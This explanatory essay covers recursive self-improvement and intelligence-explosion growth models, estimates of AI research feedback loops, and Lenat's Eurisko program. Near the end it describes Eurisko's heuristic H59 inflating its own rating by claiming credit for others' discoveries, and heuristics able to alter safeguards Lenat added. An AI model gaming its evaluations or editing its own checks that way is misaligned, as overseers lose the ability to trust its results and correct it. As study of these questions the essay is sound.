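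Speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely. Many AI programs give better answers when they have longer to compute, so on a faster machine they make better decisions in the same time. Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems, such programs tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer. He also asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that always gives the same outputs. The answer depends on the definition of intelligence. Hutter uses one that measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser (2012) suggests that a definition could also penalise the use of resources, which would make the faster program more intelligent, although both programs would still produce the same ideas.

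Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual world with fixed computing power, even if the algorithms improve. The ten-operation search shows that one better method can achieve more than any feasible speed-up. But it doesn't show that a system could keep finding such methods without more computing power, and an explosion would require many of them in a row.

### Problems that don't come apart

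The search was hard because the program learned nothing until a design was complete. If it could check each group of four steps separately, it would need at most 10,000 tests for each of the three groups, or 30,000 in total, and it would not need the eleventh operation. If it could check each step, 120 tests would be enough.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes problems that can't be divided up in this way. They have many interdependent parts, and no one can verify one step independently of the others. He suggests that some may require new kinds of understanding or "new representational frameworks" that are too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. Yudkowsky gives a biological example of interdependence. If an eye needed five separate genes, each present in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. As with the genetic code, a designer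 could plan all the parts together.

A better way of representing things should help most on these problems. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that a loosely organised collective could not, and that a speed superintelligence perhaps could too. He contrasts quality more firmly with the collective than with speed, because a group that works by dividing up tasks gains little on problems that can't be divided.

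He also speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is poorly suited to it, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. This is hard to test. Philosophers also lack an agreed way to check their answers, and a mind much better than ours might have the same problem.

### Whether minds differ only in speed and memory

Deutsch argues that people can think anything an AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". In his view, all thinking is computation, and the human brain is a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that another computer can. Technology can remove the limitations of speed and memory, because people could use the AI's own hardware to extend their brains. He therefore rejects the idea that a superintelligence could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

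Besides this argument about hardware, Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something else, he says, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

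Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog. He thinks animals lack the software for creating explanations, and that a faster animal would lack it too. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail. In his view, the one great difference in kind between minds is whether they can create explanations, and people already can. Minds with that ability can still differ in speed, memory and knowledge.

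The usual reply is that universality concerns what a system can compute given unlimited time and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short critique of Deutsch, compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable. A person with pencil and paper could work through a computer's calculations, but at one step per second they would need nearly 32,000 years to repeat what a machine doing 10¹² steps per second does in one second. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He tells Patel that people couldn't solve many instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) within the age of the universe.

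Another difficulty is that working through a computation is different from understanding it. One participant in the forum discussion says that, with unlimited time and paper, he could probably calculate an enormous mathematical function without understanding the result. A defender of Deutsch replies that Deutsch's claim about explanation was never just about computation. That may be a correct reading, but it weakens Deutsch's argument, because computer scientists can prove that one universal computer can imitate another, while nobody has a comparable proof that people can understand every explanation. An explanation could be too long or complicated for an unaided person to understand and still not be supernatural.

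Part of Deutsch's claim still holds. He gives a good reason to doubt that any idea would stay beyond people's reach no matter what tools they had. He also makes it plausible that much of what looks like a better mind is better knowledge, which one mind can pass to another. The eleventh operation is an example, since anyone could give it to the old program in one line. But none of this shows that two systems with the same budget will discover the same things, or that the old program would have discovered the pattern for itself. Yudkowsky's argument is about what a system discovers, and it does not require a seed AI to have thoughts that people could never understand.

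The program in the search example never questions its test of success. Deutsch argues that goals are ideas too, and that a thinker creates and revises them along the way. He says that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by concentrating ever more narrowly on the moves most likely to win, whereas a person might decide that an interesting game is better than a won one, or invent a new game. A system that revised its own goals might be more creative in a way that counting solutions would miss, because its new goals could make the old count irrelevant.

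### What would count as a difference in kind

If both versions of a system keep the same goals, an experimenter can compare them by giving the older one more time. Suppose the newer version solves a set of problems in an hour. If the older one solves them all in ten hours, taking about ten times as long on each, the newer one is only faster. If the older one solves some in an hour but still fails at others after a million hours, the newer one has probably gained something besides speed. An advantage that varies from problem to problem, and grows as one kind of problem gets larger, is a sign of such a gain.

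In the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the advantage of a better method grows with the number of cities. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A standard method that stores the best routes through smaller groups of cities and reuses them takes about 400 million steps, roughly 145 million times fewer than the number of routes. For 25 cities, the factor is about 15 trillion. A computer 145 million times as fast could make up for checking every route at 20 cities, but it would fall far behind at 25.

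A jump in a single score is much weaker evidence, because it may depend on the scale. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose ability, I, rises towards 1, the level of perfect play. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small, but measuring the same ability as 1/(1 − I) turns it into an increase from 10 to 100, and the score grows without limit as the program approaches perfect play.

A single great discovery would also be hard to interpret. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with Deutsch whether AI could solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Altman imagined a future model that solved it and could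 explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would convince him that the model was a general intelligence. The discovery would not show whether an older model could have found the same answer with more time, although the model's account of how it found the answer might help determine this.

The comparison also depends on what the older system receives. If it does equally well once someone gives it the newer system's methods, the two differed in knowledge, and the newer system may still be better at finding such methods. Researchers face a version of this problem when they test whether training gives a language model new abilities by letting the original model make many attempts at each question. They can't let it try forever, and an older system that fails with a million times the newer one's budget might succeed with a billion times, so an experiment can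 show only that a particular budget was not enough.

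## When the feedback runs away: the mathematical models

The program that tested every sequence built from ten operations had to do ten times as much work for each extra step. Any system that improves itself gets some amount of improvement from a given amount of research. Growth models use that relationship to calculate whether progress speeds up or slows down.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says the key issue in Good's argument is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He notes that people had modeled sharp accelerations in economic growth mathematically but had made very little attempt to formalize Good's argument. Later models quantify this return, but most of them describe growth in software efficiency rather than intelligence.

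### The basic condition

Let A be software efficiency, which is how much AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed set of computers. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on the software so far. Suppose research raises efficiency according to the formula

A = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research, R, doubles. If r is 2, doubling R makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, R has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

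Now let AI do all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast. Research then accumulates twice as quickly, so in suitable units

dR/dt = A = R^r

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the researchers do it twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. When r is 1.2, this factor is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. When r is 0.7, it is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so A grows exponentially.

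| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 3.0 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |

*Time that software efficiency takes to double, if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.*

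When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. At r = 1.2 the total is 9.2 years. Solving the equation gives the same result. If R and A both start at 1, then for any r other than 1,

R = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

When r is 1.2, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 − 0.2t, which reaches zero at t = 5. R is that expression raised to the power −5, so R becomes infinite at t = 5, which is called a finite-time singularity. When r is 0.7, the expression and R both keep increasing, but R's percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

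Yudkowsky's narrow keyhole between stopping and exploding is an r of exactly 1. But software with an r of 0.7 also does neither, since it still becomes a thousand times as efficient after half a century. (The earlier example of a system that improves at a rate equal to the square root of its ability corresponds to an r of two-thirds.) An observer would also learn little from the first few rows of data, because after two doublings, a process that will explode is less than six months ahead of one whose growth is gradually slowing.

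The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people contribute nothing and nobody adds computers, yet a shortage of computers never slows the research. It also assumes that twice as many researchers make exactly twice as much progress, that every improvement is used as soon as a researcher finds it, and that r stays the same however good the software becomes.

The model also leaves out intelligence, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026). He says such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, and may give a lower bound on what could happen. An AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and the best course would presumably combine the two.

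### Running away on speed alone

Since the model measures only efficiency, the AI researchers at the end could be the same minds as at the beginning, just faster and more numerous. Ord retells an early version of this idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose AI takes over designing them, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

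Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found that a singularity doesn't even require speed to grow exponentially. Suppose the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth 100 times as fast, and so on. If the first generation takes a year to develop its successor, the development times in years are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These add up to about 5 years after 100 generations and 14 after a million, and the total has no limit, so there is no singularity. But if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, the development times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than 1.65 years however many generations there are.

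The contrast between speed and creativity depends on how a system uses its extra speed. If it spends it on other work, it will do the same things sooner and gain nothing further. If it looks for ways to become even faster, speed alone can run away, as long as minds of its kind can always find more ways to do so.

How hard that condition is to meet depends on how the system searches. For the program with ten operations to have an r above 1, each extra step would have to make it more than ten times as fast. If each step only doubled its speed, r would be 0.3, and its progress would slow down very quickly. Adding the eleventh operation lets the program reach much longer solutions with the same work. A more creative system can therefore have a higher r, or keep its r from falling as the easy gains run out. In these terms, Yudkowsky predicts that r will drop below 1 for a system that only gets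 faster.

Solomonoff's example also has more practical problems. Ord notes that computer designers needed more and more labour and money to keep the doublings coming, and that factories can produce a new generation of chips only so quickly. Physics also limits how fast computers can become.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the basic model, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Suppose efficiency grows at some rate f(A) that depends on how high it already is. Each small increase in A then takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), and adding up all the increases from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

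t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

Ord calls the growth singular if the total is finite. The total is finite if f(A) is A raised to a power above 1, but infinite if f(A) is A × log A, although this rate also rises faster than A does. In the second case, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 2, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. After ten years A has 309 digits, but it remains finite on every date.

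Such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn from one another. Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since a small amount of duplicated work would slow the growth.

Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of a coming singularity. Suppose a measure of intelligence rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern holds, the measure will be about 310 times as high after a year, but it will never become infinite.

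Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. A formula with a singularity may still fit the facts for a while, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. The formula also helps identify what would have to change before growth reached infinity. Progress can be dangerously fast without a singularity, or even without a change in the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, a decade of progress would take a year.

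Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening, like the chess score that grows without limit as a program approaches perfect play. Once a program is perfectly reliable on a set of tasks, the average number of tasks between its mistakes becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to do anything else.

### How long one round takes

The basic model treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements come in steps. Someone has to design a new AI model, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. The generation time is how long one such cycle takes.

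If every turn takes six months, only 20 fit into a decade. Each improves the system by a finite amount, however large, so the system cannot become infinitely good within the decade. With r at 1.2 and a fixed generation time, growth would still be faster than exponential, but without the basic model's singularity. Ord concludes that once the model includes steps, this kind of growth is the normal result of strong feedback rather than a curiosity.

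Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times shrink quickly enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite time, and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Very large improvements can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of his examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows extremely fast but there is no singularity. In another, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. A still reaches infinity in a finite time, because infinitely many turns fit into that time and their small gains add up without limit.

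Doubling time can hide the difference. A six-month turn that makes a system eight times as good has an average doubling time of two months. But the first of those doublings can't help produce the second, because the new system isn't in use until the six months are up.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its harness, the code around a language model that supplies its tools and working procedure. Others, such as designing a better way to train a model, take months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out if the model itself stays the same.

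If each generation multiplies ability by the same factor and generation times have a lower limit, growth goes through four phases. At first it is exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much steeper. Finally, ability levels off when the possible improvements run out. During the second phase, an observer might reasonably fit a formula with a singularity to the data, but its predictions would fail as soon as the generation time stopped falling.

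### Computing power and experiments

The basic model also assumes that faster researchers make progress faster, but they may instead spend more of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose a research project takes five days of thinking and programming and then five days of experiments. An AI that thinks and programs a thousand times as fast would finish the project in just over five days, so the pace of research wouldn't quite double, and even unlimited speed would only double it.

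*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several such bottlenecks. Laboratories need data, and they need computing power to train models, run experiments and run the AI researchers themselves. By one estimate the paper cites, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. People may also remain a bottleneck if AI can do most parts of research but lacks the judgment to choose good questions.

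How much this matters depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. If they can, more AI labour will keep producing improvements on the same computers. If not, the supply of computing power will soon limit the speed of progress. Better software could ease the problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but larger models may require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do.

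Feedback may also be strong for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and improving the process further can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The same thing happens when a process has little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources. It may help least with new designs for the model itself, where checking takes many.

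Some software improvements help only on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency in the main stage of training improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If software progress depends this much on growing computing power, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of computers, and the basic model would overestimate their progress.

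In the most recent look inside a laboratory, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the work and had no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

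### Ideas that get harder to find

Diminishing returns don't rule out a runaway, because r already takes them into account. The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 that shows how, and economists now apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If AI supplies all the labour, L grows in proportion to A, and r is λ divided by β.

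Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r equal to 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, ideas become harder to find, and this alone would cut the growth rate by 29%. But the amount of AI labour doubles too, and even with all the duplicated work this raises the growth rate by 52%. Together the two changes raise it by 7%, so growth accelerates although ideas are getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, only the 29% cut would apply, and growth would slow down. (The gain of 7% per doubling is smaller than in the basic model, where an r of 1.2 gives 12%, because that model has no duplicated work.)

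The historical evidence fits the second case. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists find that steady progress takes ever more research. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) studied software, including AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their estimates also imply that progress would not accelerate with a constant amount of research. We can infer from this that β is above zero, but not whether λ is larger than β, which is what matters once AI does the research.

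The November 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises newer work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes runaway improvement less likely.

### Estimates of r

One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. This works when efficiency grows at a fairly steady rate, as it did until recently.

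Neither growth rate is easy to measure. Researchers estimate efficiency from how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly improvement in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and colleagues later estimated 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of making a model. In February 2026, Ho estimated tenfold a year for the same process in an article for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

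Research effort includes people, experiments and the computing power that AI researchers run on, ideally weighted by what laboratories spend on each, but most of those spending figures are missing. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling each year, and the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that effort triples each year. Combined with the threefold estimate for efficiency, this gives an r of about 1. The other estimates of efficiency give very different values of r.

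| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process | 2.1 |

If effort only doubles each year, every value of r in the table is 58% higher. We therefore can't tell from the available data whether the true value is above or below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than before, r will be lower than estimated here, unless efficiency is also improving faster.

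Even a precise value for r would describe only the past. Ord stresses that whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion and returns below it some evidence against, but growth that is slow at one stage may be fast later.

### How strong the loop is now

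In the basic model, AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. At present people do much of the work, so doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two quantities: how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and how much research effort rises when capability does. If the product of all three is above 1, software progress can accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power; if it is below 1, progress slows unless something outside the loop keeps growing.

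They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Among existing models, those trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With r at 1, the loop is strong enough if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

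The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

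Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.7 times. Disagreement about one survey answer, how much AI is helping researchers now, can account for most of this gap. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers in place of the fourfold gain, the same calculation gives a gain per point of only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

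Both estimates are uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say the least certain link is how much improvements in AI capability speed up algorithmic progress. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still speed progress up a great deal because it multiplies whatever comes in from outside, as in the earlier example of programmers working with an AI. A loop at half the required strength would eventually double the progress that new staff and computers produce by themselves. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That speedup doesn't show that the loop has reached the threshold.

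Full automation would not guarantee runaway growth either. If AI did all the research and r were 0.7, progress would still slow down, as in the first row of the table of doubling times. Similarly, Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The loop could also run away in a narrow set of abilities, because it requires only that AI become better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. AI might become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at other work. It would then be far better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful to most of its users.

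### Loops that run through money and chips

Better AI also earns more money, which laboratories can spend on computers and data. Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to reach in models that include these feedback loops, because several loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. The loops already exist on a small scale, since a company with better AI can afford more chips, but they are slower than a loop that involves only software.

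Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two hardware loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it improves chip production. These loops might still produce an explosion even if software progress levels off. It would start more gradually because factories take time to build, but it could eventually become very fast. A low r for software therefore makes a sudden runaway less likely but doesn't rule out a slower one.

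### The conditions and the present evidence

A runaway driven by software would have to meet the first five of these conditions. The last applies only to singular growth.

- AI must be able to do the whole of the research with little human help. It can't yet: Naam finds in OpenAI's own data for the first seven months of 2026 that its models reached 80% success without help only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes.
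- The loop must be strong enough, which means a product above 1 in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Their figures put it at about 0.6 or less, and it seems to be rising.
- Computing power and experiments must not hold the research back. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.
- The system must have enough data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this is easier in mathematics and programming, where an AI can write its own problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Most other work has no such check.
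- Large improvements must remain possible. Forethought suggests that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of software, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, though that includes gains from hardware. Ord warns that progress could stall much earlier because of limitations in the AI that starts the process.
- The generation time must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord thinks this very unlikely, and he suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times so that others can follow how they change.

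## Eurisko, an early program that wrote its own heuristics

Unlike growth models, which reduce an improver to a few numbers, Eurisko was an actual program that could change part of its own improver. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976, developed it at Stanford University, and described many of these changes in detail. Eurisko looked for new ideas in several fields by following heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and could also apply them to each other.

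Lenat built Eurisko because his earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had stopped producing good concepts. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics for combining and altering them. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how it progressed from sets to numbers, arithmetic and primes. But after about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets, not numbers. Adding new ones helped only slightly, so he decided that the next program should find its own.

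### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Eurisko stores every concept as a "unit", a record with labelled slots (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). In a war game, the unit for an energy gun has slots for the damage it does, the class of weapon it belongs to and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit. Its "If" slots contain tests of whether it applies, and its "Then" slots contain the actions it takes. Because heuristics act on units, one heuristic can create, alter or rate another.

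Each topic, such as games or number theory, has an agenda of tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. The program takes the top task, finds heuristics that might help, and runs them until it finishes the task or uses up the time allotted. It then records what happened. A failed task may go back on the agenda, along with new tasks that could help it succeed.

In one case Lenat describes, a heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic was to generalise any operation with a record of success, so the program added generalising H12 to its agenda. When that task reached the top, a heuristic for generalising found that H12's preliminary check joined several tests with AND. It made a copy that joined them with OR, so a situation had to pass only one test instead of all of them.

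The copy passed its preliminary check much more often, but the fuller check showed that it was relevant no more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's If slot, and another prohibited generalising a preliminary check. Most such rules are too broad, so the program followed each one only some of the time and tracked how well it worked. It eventually kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of the preliminary-check rule.

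The new rules changed how Eurisko improved itself, because they affected how it wrote later heuristics. But they only steered it away from one kind of wasted effort, and Lenat does not compare its progress with and without them.

Lenat does make such a comparison for another task, a simulation of evolving animals. Eurisko identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and turned these patterns into heuristics for choosing mutations. One animal acquired thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Yudkowsky argued that blind evolution has great difficulty finding coordinated changes like these. Lenat says the animals hardly progressed when mutations were random but progressed rapidly when heuristics guided the mutations. This is the best evidence in his paper that learned heuristics made the program better at making improvements, although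 he gives no figures.

Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its control code, which chose the topics, tasks and heuristics. He stored this code as units so that the program could edit it, but the edits "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko had a little more success with small pieces of Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in. It found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object, could sometimes replace EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same contents. Most of these replacements in its own code caused errors, but a few improved it, though only by making the program faster.

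### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for Traveller, a game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The battles require few tactics, and the better fleet usually wins.

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that this kind of fleet was best, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and wrote rules that might explain why one design had beaten another. It tested these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that passed to guide further changes.

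According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and its opponent had one. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

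One of Eurisko's ideas came from an accident in a simulated battle, when the only survivor on one side was a tiny lifeboat that the other fleet could not hit. Eurisko regularly included such a ship in its fleet from then on, and looked for a ship that could destroy one. It found a design that had a very accurate weapon but almost no defences, and was useless against normal ships. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that his side could repeatedly withdraw its damaged ships for repairs while the unhittable one held off the enemy.

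Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed only 99. The first hit then left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought it helped that the program had no common sense and so had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. Its ideas were new and valuable within the game, though he doubted that they had much use in real naval design. People could find some of them too, since a similar but less extreme fleet came second.

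The organisers changed the rules for 1982, making many of the old designs illegal or useless. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time for the program a year earlier. But Eurisko had kept its general heuristics, such as one recommending values near, but not at, the extreme. Its new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and it won again. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

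This second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because Eurisko carried over mainly a way of finding fleets rather than a finished fleet. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he does not report trying the 1981 version of the program on the 1982 rules, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from Eurisko's own heuristics.

### Lenat's part in the results

Lenat usually let Eurisko run overnight. Each morning he deleted heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%, adding that "neither party could have won alone". He said Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of its time.

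The split was only Lenat's estimate, but it means that he and Eurisko together made the improvements that led to the victory. Without a run in which he didn't intervene, it is hard to say what the program's 40% would have achieved on its own.

Eurisko needed some supervision. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was rated so highly. He later found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its rating rose because of other heuristics' work, an early example of a gain that comes from faulty evaluation.

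This was hard to prevent because heuristics could alter any of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code beyond their reach. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written, and fortunately it was itself one of the first deleted. The ratings were clearly not enough to show which changes were useful. Lenat's corrections also make it harder to judge the program by its results.

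### Why the language mattered

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown ask why the programs had worked at all. They emphasise representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. Lenat explains the argument in detail in his own paper from the same year.

AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that the thing was a set and that each of its members was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics. AM was in effect searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happened to be interesting.

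The definitions later grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. As in the earlier search with ten operations, longer ideas were much harder to find.

When Lenat first tried to make a program modify heuristics, each heuristic had just one If slot and one Then slot, and many of these slots contained more than a page of code. Almost every change made a heuristic useless or harmful. Over six years, he split the code among many specialised slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three. The same methods of combining and altering code then began to produce good heuristics.

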